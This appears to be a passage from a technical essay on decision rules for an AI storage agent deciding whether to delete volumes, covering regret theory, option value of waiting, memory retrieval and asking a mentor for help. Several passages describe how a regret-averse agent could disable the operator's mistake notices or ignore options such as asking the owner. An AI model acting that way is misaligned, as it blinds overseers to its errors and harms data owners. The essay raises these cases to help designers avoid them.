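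One defence is that regret is about forgone opportunities, so a new opportunity should matter. This makes some sense for a person who will later dwell on what they missed, but less for an agent whose tools change, because anyone who can add a tool to the agent's list could steer its choices even if the agent never uses that tool.

In Quiggin's version, an added option can't affect the choice if another option does better in every state. For example, adding an option that paid 9 or −1,100 would leave the existing regrets unchanged, because plain deletion does better in both states. The reckless option does matter because it has the best payoff in one state.

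A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the comparison list in advance, for example by calculating regret only against options the operator has approved. Battigalli and colleagues describe a related model in which people compare their result with only some of the alternatives. A fixed list makes the scores stable, but someone still has to justify what goes on it.

Letting the agent write the list of options is especially risky. An agent that considers only one option has zero regret whatever happens, because it has nothing to compare the result with. Training a model to report low anticipated regret could therefore reward it for overlooking alternatives, such as making a copy or asking the owner.

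### Preferences that go in circles

Comparing options in pairs can produce a different fault. Consider three cleanup plans whose payoffs depend on three equally likely states.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Each plan has an average payoff of 4. Plan A's payoff is 8 higher than plan B's in one state and 4 lower in each of the other two. If the agent squares these differences and keeps their signs, A beats B by 64 − 16 − 16 = 32. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that compared plans two at a time could therefore keep switching forever, and if each switch cost money, it would keep losing money without getting a better plan.

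People's preferences sometimes form a cycle too. Bikhchandani and Segal cite an experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden with three states whose probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first option paid 18 in the first state and nothing otherwise, the second paid 8 in the first two states, and the third paid 4 in every state. Many participants preferred the first to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first.

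It isn't clear how much regret explains such choices. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) reports that in later experiments, the patterns predicted by regret theory appeared when the presentation made regret salient but seemed to disappear when it didn't. In the experiment in *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017), most people were averse to regret but didn't show the attitudes to risk that the theory predicts.

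Bikhchandani and Segal argue that circular choices may be less common when the stakes are large, because people think harder about buying a house than about a bet of a few dollars. This argument doesn't apply to an agent programmed with the formula, since the software will use it whatever the stakes. They also prove that if a regret rule weights its ψ values by probability, as the formula above does, a single cycle implies others everywhere, both among options that are almost identical and among options that are arbitrarily far apart.

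A designer can choose a ψ that avoids cycles only by returning to expected utility, which is expected value with the payoffs adjusted for how much each outcome matters. Bikhchandani and Segal show that this holds for pairwise regret preferences when the options depend on the same events, as the volume options do. If each option's risk is independent of the others', some other cycle-free (transitive) theories can also accommodate regret.

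Scoring every option against the best on one fixed list prevents cycles, because each option gets a single number. Plans A, B and C tie under this method. However, these numbers depend on which options are on the list.

Economists have also derived minimax regret from sets of axioms, or basic principles of choice. Battigalli and colleagues cite Takashi Hayashi (2008) and Jörg Stoye (2011). The axioms help a designer see what the rule commits an agent to, but a reckless option can still change the choice between leaving and archiving.

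### Regret and feedback

The regret table assumes that the comparison with the best option will always be possible. People often don't find out what a rejected option would have given them, and this affects how much regret they expect.

Zeelenberg describes experiments in which he and his colleagues offered people two equally attractive gambles, one safer than the other. Participants knew they would learn the result of the gamble they chose. In one condition they would also learn the safer gamble's result even if they turned it down, and in another they would learn the riskier one's. Most people chose the safer gamble in the first condition, and more people chose the riskier gamble in the second. In both cases, this choice protected them from learning the result of the gamble they had turned down.

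A study of Dutch lotteries, cited by Krähmer and Stone, found something similar outside the laboratory. One lottery draws winning postcodes, so people who don't play can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Anticipated regret predicted who played this lottery, but not who played the ordinary state lottery, where people who don't play never learn whether they would have won.

Battigalli and colleagues show how feedback can change a choice even when regret is proportional to the payoff gap. Suppose a safe option pays 1, and a risky one pays 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Choosing the risky option always reveals its result, and its expected regret is 0.4. If the person would also learn the risky option's result after choosing the safe one, the safe option's expected regret is 0.6, and the risky option is better for any θ.

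If choosing the safe option means never finding out how the risky one would have turned out, the person can compare the payoff of 1 only with the risky option's average of 1.2, so the regret is 0.2. The safe option is now worth 1 − 0.2θ and the risky one 1.2 − 0.4θ. Anyone with θ above 1 will choose the safe option, giving up 0.2 on average to avoid finding out.

An agent built to minimise its own later regret could behave in the same way. Suppose that archiving a volume normally produces a notice if the owner has to restore it, and that the agent can give up 1 unit of value to switch these notices off. With notices on, archiving has an expected value of 7.86 and an expected regret of 2.09. With notices off, the value falls to 6.86, but the agent never learns which state was true, so it regrets only the 1 unit it gave up. If θ = 1, the agent scores 5.77 with notices on and 5.86 with them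 off. It will therefore switch them off, even though its operator needs them to discover mistakes.

Feedback that comes too late causes a different failure. In a climate policy example, Battigalli and colleagues note that people who die before a policy's results are known can't regret choosing it, even if they care about those results. A software agent's session may likewise end before anyone misses the deleted data. If the agent calculates squared regret when the session ends, it can only compare deletion's average payoff of 4.95 with archiving's 7.86, which gives deletion a score of about 8.5 instead of 5,000. Leaving the volume scores about 62, so deletion again looks better than leaving it, and squaring no longer provides the protection it was supposed to.

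Krähmer and Stone extend regret to a series of decisions and find that it can make people stick with an earlier choice, because switching may reveal what they would have gained by choosing differently from the start. In one example, an investor gets bad news about a risky project. Abandoning the project makes the original choice a definite mistake, but if the investor continues, it may still turn out well. An agent with similar motives might carry on with a failing data migration when it should stop. Krähmer and Stone also find an opposing tendency to make up for missed opportunities, which grows stronger as the later decision becomes more important.

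### What a designer should copy

Zeelenberg argues that acting on anticipated regret can be rational if people predict the feeling accurately, because avoiding a painful emotion is a real benefit. He also reports an argument by the psychologists John Hershey and Jonathan Baron that people deciding for others should ignore their own regret, since others will live with the consequences. An agent managing a company's storage is in that position, because the losses that matter are those of the data's owner.

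A designer can therefore use the regret formula without copying the human tendency to avoid bad news. The agent should calculate decision regret for every possible state before it acts, whether or not it will ever learn which state was true. The payoffs should measure harm to the owner, including harm that appears after the session ends. This removes the incentive to disable notices, because disabling them lowers the payoff by one unit and doesn't reduce any regret in the table.

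Minimax regret is most useful when the agent can list the important outcomes but has no good basis for their probabilities. With reliable probabilities, expected value makes better use of the information, and its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which others are available. Both methods require a payoff for each outcome. When the designer can't say which goals will matter later, one reason to use attainable utility preservation is to avoid regretting a lost ability. This method penalizes actions that change how well an agent could pursue other goals.

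### Regret measurements on language models

An agent may already choose roughly as these formulas recommend, depending on the language model it is based on. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models, 360 people and an ideal chooser that always maximises expected payoff chose between pairs of gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the ideal chooser's. For leading conversational models the correlations were below 0.5, and reordering the options or describing them as losses instead of gains often changed the answer.

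Ge and colleagues fitted the models' choices to prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. They didn't fit a regret model, so their results can't show whether any of the models give extra weight to large regrets. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of gambles. Still, a model that already maximises expected payoff would gain nothing from an instruction to minimise expected regret.

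All the models chose somewhat differently when they saw a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, and the change was much larger for conversational models. This matters for an agent that learns about risk from its own logs. If 0.5% of volumes hold live data, a log of 20 deletions has about a 90% chance of containing no loss, and a log of 100 has about a 61% chance. An agent that relied on such a log could easily leave the live state out of its regret table.

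In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the regret of a model's actions from estimates of the model's own beliefs and preferences. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made.

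They then split the expected regret of each move into two parts. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. The rest is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from knowing the true state before choosing.

The volume example shows why the split is useful. Deletion has an expected regret of 5.00. Of this, 2.91 is the gap between deleting and archiving (7.86 − 4.95), which the agent could have avoided with the information it had. The other 2.09 comes from not knowing whether the data is live. Archiving has no gap, so its expected regret is just the unavoidable 2.09. That 2.09 is also the most that any answer about the volume could be worth, so methods for deciding when to ask a person use it to value questions.

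Okcu and colleagues compared moves the model was forced to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning. Across 3,194 decisions, the average belief–action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions became more consistent with its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became less certain. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to move into the wall.

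These regret figures are rough because the estimated preferences predicted the model's choices poorly. On states not used in the fitting, they correctly predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the preferences separately for the two stages, so part of the fall in the gap could come from using different preferences to measure it.

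Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, it usually did so hundreds of words or word fragments later. If tool-calling agents behave similarly, an agent told to write out a regret table before deleting a volume might settle on deletion before it finishes the table. But when the researchers replaced the model's earlier reasoning in the maze with reasoning from another decision, its choice followed the replacement text. A designer could therefore have ordinary software calculate the regrets and give the model the finished table before it starts to reason.

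## Pricing the option to wait

All the options scored so far require a final decision now, so leaving the volume has meant leaving it for good. An agent that is in no hurry could instead leave the volume for now and decide later, when it may know more. Economists have a method for valuing this extra choice that uses probabilities and payoffs and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to regret or risk.

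### What a plain cost-benefit sum misses

The method comes from two economics papers about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

In a simple cost-benefit analysis, a planner replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and approves a project if the total is positive. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method approves too many irreversible projects when more information will arrive later. A planner who cuts down a forest now loses the chance to use that information when deciding whether to keep it, and the averages don't include this loss.

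The result holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average payoff. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof. Let u(a, s) be the payoff of choosing option a later, in state s. A planner who will know the state by then can expect E[max u(a, s)], the average of the best payoff in each state. A planner who will learn nothing can expect only max E[u(a, s)], the best of the averages. The first value is never smaller than the second, because the informed planner could always ignore the information and make the same choice as the uninformed one. Fisher remarks that generations of analysts, himself included, still used the averages.

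Suppose the agent can only delete the volume or leave it. Waiting one period lowers the payoff of deleting an unneeded volume from 10 to 9, but the agent then learns whether the data is live.

- Deleting now is still worth 4.95.
- Waiting, learning the truth and then choosing is worth 0.995 × 9 + 0.005 × 0 = 8.955.
- Waiting, learning nothing and then deleting is worth 0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 3.955.

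A plain cost-benefit calculation favors deletion, because deleting is worth 4.95 and leaving the volume for good is worth 0. Waiting is worth almost twice as much as deleting. If the loss from delay exceeds about 5.03 units, however, the agent should delete at once, even though deletion is irreversible. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's account, in which irreversibility lowers a project's net benefit, but that benefit may still be large enough to justify the project.

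### Two measures of option value

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and both go by the name "option value". The quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the agent waits:

quasi-option value = (value of waiting with learning) − (value of waiting without learning)

For the volume, this is 8.955 − 3.955 = 5.00, the expected value of a 0.5% chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000. Michael Hanemann developed this interpretation in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989).

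Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used a different measure in their 1994 book on business investment. It compares an agent that can wait with one that must act now or never:

Dixit–Pindyck value = max(act now, wait with learning) − max(act now, never act)

For the volume, the option to wait is worth 8.955 − 4.95 = 4.005, which is the most the agent should give up for the right to postpone the decision.

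*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now and will sell for either 300 or 100 from the next period on, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, but waiting a period and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, 173. Waiting without learning would be worth 545, so the quasi-option value is 227 after rounding.

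Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate corrected him in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), splitting the Dixit–Pindyck value into a gain from information and an effect of postponement. For the volume, information adds 5.00 and postponement subtracts 0.995 on average, leaving 4.005.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the general relation and a decision rule for each measure. He adds a "simple option value", which is what the chance to act later is worth if the agent learns nothing. Here it is 3.955, because the agent would otherwise leave the volume for good and get 0. The agent should act now only if

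net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Deleting now has a net present value of 4.95. Waiting is worth 8.955, the sum of the quasi-option value (5.00) and the simple option value (3.955), so the agent should wait. Leaving out the simple option value can give the wrong answer. If the probability of live data were 0.4%, deleting now would be worth 5.96 and the quasi-option value would be only 4.00. An agent that compared just these two numbers would delete the volume, although waiting would be worth 8.96.

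The Dixit–Pindyck value gives a simpler rule. The agent should wait if the value is positive and follow the plain cost-benefit result if it is zero. Traeger recommends this measure for making the decision and the quasi-option value for explaining the trade-off.

The table shows how both measures change with the probability of live data.

| Probability of live data | Delete now | Wait and learn | Wait, learn nothing | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
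|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 9.495 | 8.996 | 8.496 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 4.950 | 8.955 | 3.955 | 5.000 | 4.005 |
| 5% | −40.500 | 8.550 | 0 | 8.550 | 8.550 |
| 50% | −495.000 | 4.500 | 0 | 4.500 | 4.500 |

At 0.05%, information would still be useful, but it isn't worth the delay. The agent should delete at once whenever the probability is below about 0.1%. At 5% and 50%, an agent that couldn't wait would leave the volume alone, so the agent loses nothing by postponing deletion and the two measures agree. Information is worth less at 50% than at 5% because the agent is more likely to leave the volume alone even with the information.

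If the agent can also archive the volume, now or later, for a small reduction in payoff, it has much less reason to wait. The quasi-option value falls from 5.00 to 2.09. Waiting is then only 1.095 units better than archiving at once, and it is no longer worthwhile if the delay reduces the payoff by more than about 2.1 units.

### Counting the value of learning once

The economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused this value with the net benefit of waiting. In their model, learning can't have a negative value, but the losses from delay can exceed the value of learning, as they do in the first row of the table.

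Quasi-option value has been described as a tax that corrects a planner who ignores future information. An agent that ignores this information values deleting now at 4.95 and waiting at 3.955, so it deletes. If the designer subtracts a tax of 5.00 from the value of deletion, that value drops to −0.05 and the agent waits. When nobody can calculate the tax, the side-effect penalties used in AI safety can serve as rough substitutes.

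An agent that already plans to use what it learns should not also subtract the quasi-option value from the value of deleting. If the probability of live data is 0.08%, deleting now is worth 9.19 and waiting is worth 8.99, so the agent should delete. Subtracting the quasi-option value of 0.80 would make it wait even though deleting is worth more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes Freeman and his co-authors as saying that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no need to calculate the quasi-option value. Giving the agent a "wait and check again" option with its own payoffs is therefore safer than adding a general bonus for caution.

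Good payoff estimates may also matter more than a refined treatment of waiting. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but affected the decision less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, the −1,000 for losing live data is a guess, and it could easily affect the agent's decision more than the value of waiting does.

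### When waiting doesn't help

Waiting has no quasi-option value if the agent will learn nothing. An agent learns little about a detached disk just by waiting, because no program is using the disk. It will find out that the data is still needed only if somebody looks for the data and complains.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assign a probability q to information arriving. Waiting to delete the volume is then worth 3.955 + 5q, which is better than deleting it now only if q is above about 0.2. If somebody needs the data about once a year, the chance that they will need it in a given week is around 2%. A week's pause would therefore do little good unless the agent used it to investigate, for example by asking the owner.

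In other cases, the agent can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil under the seabed, which a company can confirm only by drilling. Some development then makes sense because the outcome is uncertain. But they argue that such cases are less common than they seem. Biologists, for example, can study the value of a threatened plant species without clearing its habitat.

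Attanasi and Montesano assume that developing more gives a better chance of learning, as when loggers discover more about a forest's species by felling more of it. In their model, the value of such a test often favours partial development, whereas waiting for outside information always leads to developing everything or nothing. The option to test can lead a planner to preserve more than they would without it, because a limited trial replaces full development.

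An agent could delete one of a hundred similar volumes to see whether anyone complains. Weber and colleagues' "pseudo-delete", which only hides the volume at first, could give the agent the same information without losing the volume. If the volume is still in use, hiding it is also better than simply waiting, because it prompts complaints that leaving the volume in place would not.

Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but the warming that occurs while they wait for better science may also be irreversible. In the storage task, the disk might fill up during the delay and stop a service from recording customers' orders. If this causes a loss of 50, waiting is worse than deleting once the probability of the loss exceeds about 0.08. The case for acting quickly is stronger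 when an agent has found a leaked password, since an intruder could use it while the agent waits.

Calling one option "irreversible" can hide the permanent losses that other options would cause. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. An agent should therefore check what each option, including doing nothing, would make unrecoverable.

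### Choosing how much to do now

Arrow and Fisher's result is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Often an agent also has to choose an amount, such as how many of a thousand old volumes to delete today. The *irreversibility effect* is the claim that someone who expects better information should take a more flexible first step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define it as

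|x_more − x̂| ≤ |x_less − x̂|

Here x_more is the best first step if the agent will learn more later, x_less is the best first step if it will learn less, and x̂ is the step that leaves the most flexibility. If the agent can't undo deletions, x̂ is to delete nothing. The effect then means that an agent that expects to learn more tomorrow should delete no more today than it would if it expected to learn less.

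Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether the prospect of better information should make the first step smaller or larger. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein found a condition that does. Let J(x, π) be the best expected payoff from the second step, given a first step x and the beliefs π that the agent holds after receiving the information. The slope of J with respect to x shows how much a slightly larger first step would add to later payoffs. If this slope is a concave function of π, better information lowers the best x. If it is convex, better information raises it. This is because more informative signals move beliefs further from their starting point, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average, while for a convex function it raises the average.

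A batch of volumes meets the concave version of the condition if its total payoff is the sum of the individual volumes' payoffs. Deleting a volume early gives up the choice of whether to delete it later, and that choice is worth more when the agent expects to know more by then.

Narain and colleagues dispute other economists' conclusion that the irreversibility effect often fails, partly because some conditions that earlier papers called necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also reconsider Epstein's example of a firm that must choose its machinery before learning the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Buying less machinery keeps more levels of output within reach if workers can easily replace machines, and buying more does so if they can't. Better information can therefore lead the firm to buy either less or more machinery, and either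 choice can preserve flexibility.

A storage agent could face a similar problem. If the storage is full, the agent has no room for backups and can't safely make later changes. Deleting a few volumes that are certainly unneeded might then keep more options open, even though leaving every volume in place looks more flexible.

Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions. One involves an unusually shaped benefit function that they consider unrealistic. The other is a saver who will learn about investment returns before deciding how much to save in the second period. Saving everything at first would leave the most flexibility. But if the saver strongly prefers even spending over time, better information can lead to less saving at first, because the saver will be able to use the remaining money better later and spends more now to keep the periods balanced. An agent with a fixed budget might behave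 this way if its designer rewards steady daily results instead of the total.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, offers a more practical test, under which the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. Deletion usually passes this test, because learning that a volume was important is of little use after it has been deleted.

### Option value compared with regret

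The quasi-option value of 5.00 equals the expected regret of deleting the volume, because learning the truth is worth exactly the regret it would remove.

Calculating option value requires a probability for each state and a model of what the agent will learn, when, and how reliably, but it doesn't require θ or an exponent to express an attitude to regret. Option value also gives the agent a reason to keep notices about its mistakes switched on, whereas aversion to regret can lead it to switch them off.

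Minimax regret works badly when waiting might not reveal anything. If waiting is sure to reveal the truth, the largest regret from waiting is 1, for the delay. An agent following the rule therefore waits rather than deleting or leaving the volume, even if the chance of live data is one in a billion. If there is any chance that waiting will reveal nothing, the largest regret from waiting rises to at least 10, the same as for leaving the volume for good. Option value changes gradually as the information becomes less reliable. But when the designer has little idea what the agent might learn, a precise option value would be misleading, and a cautious rule with fewer inputs may work better.

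### Keeping a route back to the evidence

A language agent that works on a project for weeks can't always keep the whole history in view, so it saves notes. If the notes leave out a fact that later becomes important, the agent can recover it only if it has kept the original records and knows where to find them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, treat this route back to the evidence as an option and calculate its value:

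V = E[max(G − c, 0)] − c₀

G is the reduction in expected loss from reading the evidence in the situation that has arisen, c is the loss added by reading it, and c₀ is the loss added by keeping the route available. The maximum appears because the agent can look at the situation first and read the evidence only if G is greater than c.

In one example, an agent can release a product only if one project is finished and another has a valid audit receipt. Each condition is true with probability ½. The agent's notes record whether the project is finished but not whether the receipt is valid. Reading the receipt reduces the expected loss by 3/8 if the project is finished, because the receipt then also affects the release, but by only 1/8 if the project is unfinished, because the release can't go ahead anyway.

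Suppose reading the receipt lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4 and keeping the route lowers it by 1/32. The agent should then read the receipt only when the project is finished, which gives the route a net value of ½ × (3/8 − 1/4) − 1/32 = 1/32. Reading it every time would leave the agent worse off than having no route.

Once the project is finished, trying to read the receipt is worthwhile if attempts fail less than a third of the time. Keeping the route is worthwhile only if those attempts fail less than a sixth of the time, because the agent pays for the route even when it never uses it.

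The formula also gives the value of the archive copy of the storage volume. Making the copy costs 2 units. If the data is live, restoring it costs 18 and avoids a loss of 1,000. The copy is therefore worth 0.005 × (1,000 − 18) − 2 = 2.91, which is the difference between archiving and plain deletion.

Lin and colleagues tested how much access to old records helps, using 3,075 questions from three sets of long conversations. With only its saved notes, a DeepSeek model scored 0.388 on one set. Adding passages retrieved from the original conversations raised this to 0.598. On another set, the score rose only from 0.581 to 0.596, which could be chance. The software retrieved passages for every question, so the results show that the records can help, but not whether an agent can tell when they are worth reading. Lin and colleagues propose an experiment to test that.

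Their calculations also suggest when an agent should store a fact itself instead of its location. Suppose storing the fact counts as a loss of 1, storing its location as a loss of 0.1, and each later lookup as a further 0.02. If the agent will probably need the fact but would lose only 1 without it, storing the location is better. But suppose the agent has a 1% chance of needing the fact, would lose 1,000 without it, and has a 20% chance of finding that the stored location no longer works. The expected loss from relying on the location is then 2.10, over twice the loss from storing the fact. One such fact is that a particular volume holds the only copy of a customer's records, so an agent with permission to delete volumes should keep that fact in its own notes.

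## Deciding when to ask for help

An agent can learn in a day from a volume's owner what it might otherwise wait months to find out. But each question takes someone's time, so the agent has to decide when to ask and what to ask about. Learning theorists have studied when to ask, using agents that start with no knowledge of their environment and can ask a supervisor, called the mentor, what to do.

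### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behavior and keep what works. The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't go back afterwards, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result here.

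*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways researchers have dealt with irreversible errors. Most assume that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone periodically resets it. Others give the agent enough knowledge at the start to avoid such errors, such as a policy that is certain to be safe. The least common approach is to let the agent ask for help.

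Some definitions of regret leave out the lasting harm of an irreversible action because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that has entered Hell, where every action is equally bad, counts as acting optimally from then on. By this standard, a storage agent that erased a customer's only records would have no further regret as long as it managed the remaining disks well.

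The usual goal in learning theory, that average regret per round should approach zero, can also permit disaster. Suppose an agent has a 1/T chance of causing a catastrophe in each of T rounds. The average loss per round is 1/T, which vanishes as T grows. But the chance of getting through every round is

(1 − 1/T)ᵀ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

An agent that runs a 1/T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds has about a 37% chance of surviving them all, whether T is a thousand or a million. For survival to be nearly certain, the total risk across all rounds has to approach zero, not just the average risk per round. A risk of 1/T² per round would be low enough, giving a 99.9% chance of survival over a thousand rounds.

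### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this stricter goal into their model. In each round t, the agent sees an input xₜ that describes the situation. It then either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened already. "Catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm, so losing one customer's data would count. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

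μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs across all rounds minus the product of the agent's. The agent could keep regret at zero by asking for help in every round, so Plaut and colleagues also require that the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, because an operator can see whether a deletion caused a disaster but not how likely the disaster was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to new situations. The model therefore assumes *local generalization*: if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

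L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. Advice about one situation is then nearly as good in a very similar one.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking for help at a constant rate. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one, so if it rarely asks, it has to guess in most of them.

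For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and only 100 questions, and L is 1. A wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent will choose wrongly in about 495,000 rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would certainly avoid it.

This is a worst case, in which the mentor's behavior has no pattern that would let the agent predict one section from another. When the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn, the agent can do much better with a simple method:

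1. It gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. From time to time it asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. In each new situation, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

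The similar case in step 3 must be one where the mentor took the same action that the policy proposes. If the policy proposes deleting a volume, the agent needs a similar volume that the mentor deleted. An almost identical volume that the mentor kept is no evidence that deletion is safe.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. Total regret is at most roughly the number of mistakes times L times the distance threshold. The threshold shrinks as the number of decisions, T, grows, so an agent with more decisions ahead has to ask for help over smaller differences.

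Regret and the rate of asking for help both approach zero if the class of possible mentor policies has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force by choosing each situation in response to what the agent has done. They also approach zero if the class has a finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding limit on its complexity, and the situations are "smooth", meaning spread out instead of concentrated at points an adversary has picked.

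The rule "delete any volume that has been idle for more than d days" shows the difference between the Littlestone and VC dimensions. If the agent doesn't know d, an adversary can keep presenting volumes whose idle times fall in the gap between the longest-idle volume the mentor has kept and the shortest-idle volume the mentor has deleted. The agent may guess wrong every time, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But the VC dimension is only 1, and if idle times are spread out, few volumes will fall in the gap as it shrinks.

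### Earning reward without resets

An agent that has work to do must both avoid catastrophe and get the work done. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent could earn high reward when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets it. The later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proves that it can. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

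The first reduction starts with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round. The new agent asks for help at random, in an average of k out of T rounds, and runs the original algorithm only on those rounds. If the original has regret of at most R(k) over k rounds, the new agent's regret is at most (T/k) × R(k). For example, if the original makes at most 5 mistakes and the new agent asks in a tenth of rounds, the new agent makes at most 50 mistakes on average.

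The second reduction adds the similarity check. If the check keeps the extra risk of each mistake below 0.0001, those 50 mistakes add at most 0.005 to the total risk. With the check, the agent has to ask more questions, because it needs advice about every region of situations it visits.

The third reduction keeps the same algorithm. Because the agent never uses the payoffs, its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These include functions that measure the chance of moving into any given set of states. Low regret on all of them means the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor and so earns nearly the same reward. One departure from the mentor's path can affect every later reward, which multiplies the bound by about T.

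Plaut and colleagues measure regret here by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows in every later round, so making average regret vanish is again a safe goal. An agent with a 1/T chance per round of losing all later reward would earn about 37% less than the mentor on average, so it would not meet that goal.

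### What the guarantees assume

The bounds get worse quickly as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows. With n features, both the regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and a logarithm. Dividing by T gives a factor for how fast the rate of asking falls.

| Features (n) | Factor after a million decisions | Decisions needed for a factor of 10% |
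|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 18% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Three features might describe a storage volume's size, age and last use, but not its contents. The figures for how many questions an agent needs to ask are upper bounds, so it could need fewer in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent a set of examples at the start would help considerably, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

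Measuring similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat them as very different. Two detached volumes can have the same size, age and tags even though only one holds the payroll records. The agent needs to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to build a detector that does this. It doesn't need to know L or have a full description of each situation.

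The mentor also has to be competent, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. If a mentor destroys live data once in every thousand volumes, an agent that imitates the mentor perfectly will destroy it just as often. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for the task.

The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues requires the agent to know the class of policies that contains the mentor's, observe the full state and have a mentor available whenever it needs one. It also takes a lot of computation, and Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use. A designer can still copy its main idea, which is to ask when no similar case supports the proposed action. The agent then gets advice before it acts, whereas the robots in *When to Ask for Help* may need a person to rescue them from a state they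 have already entered.
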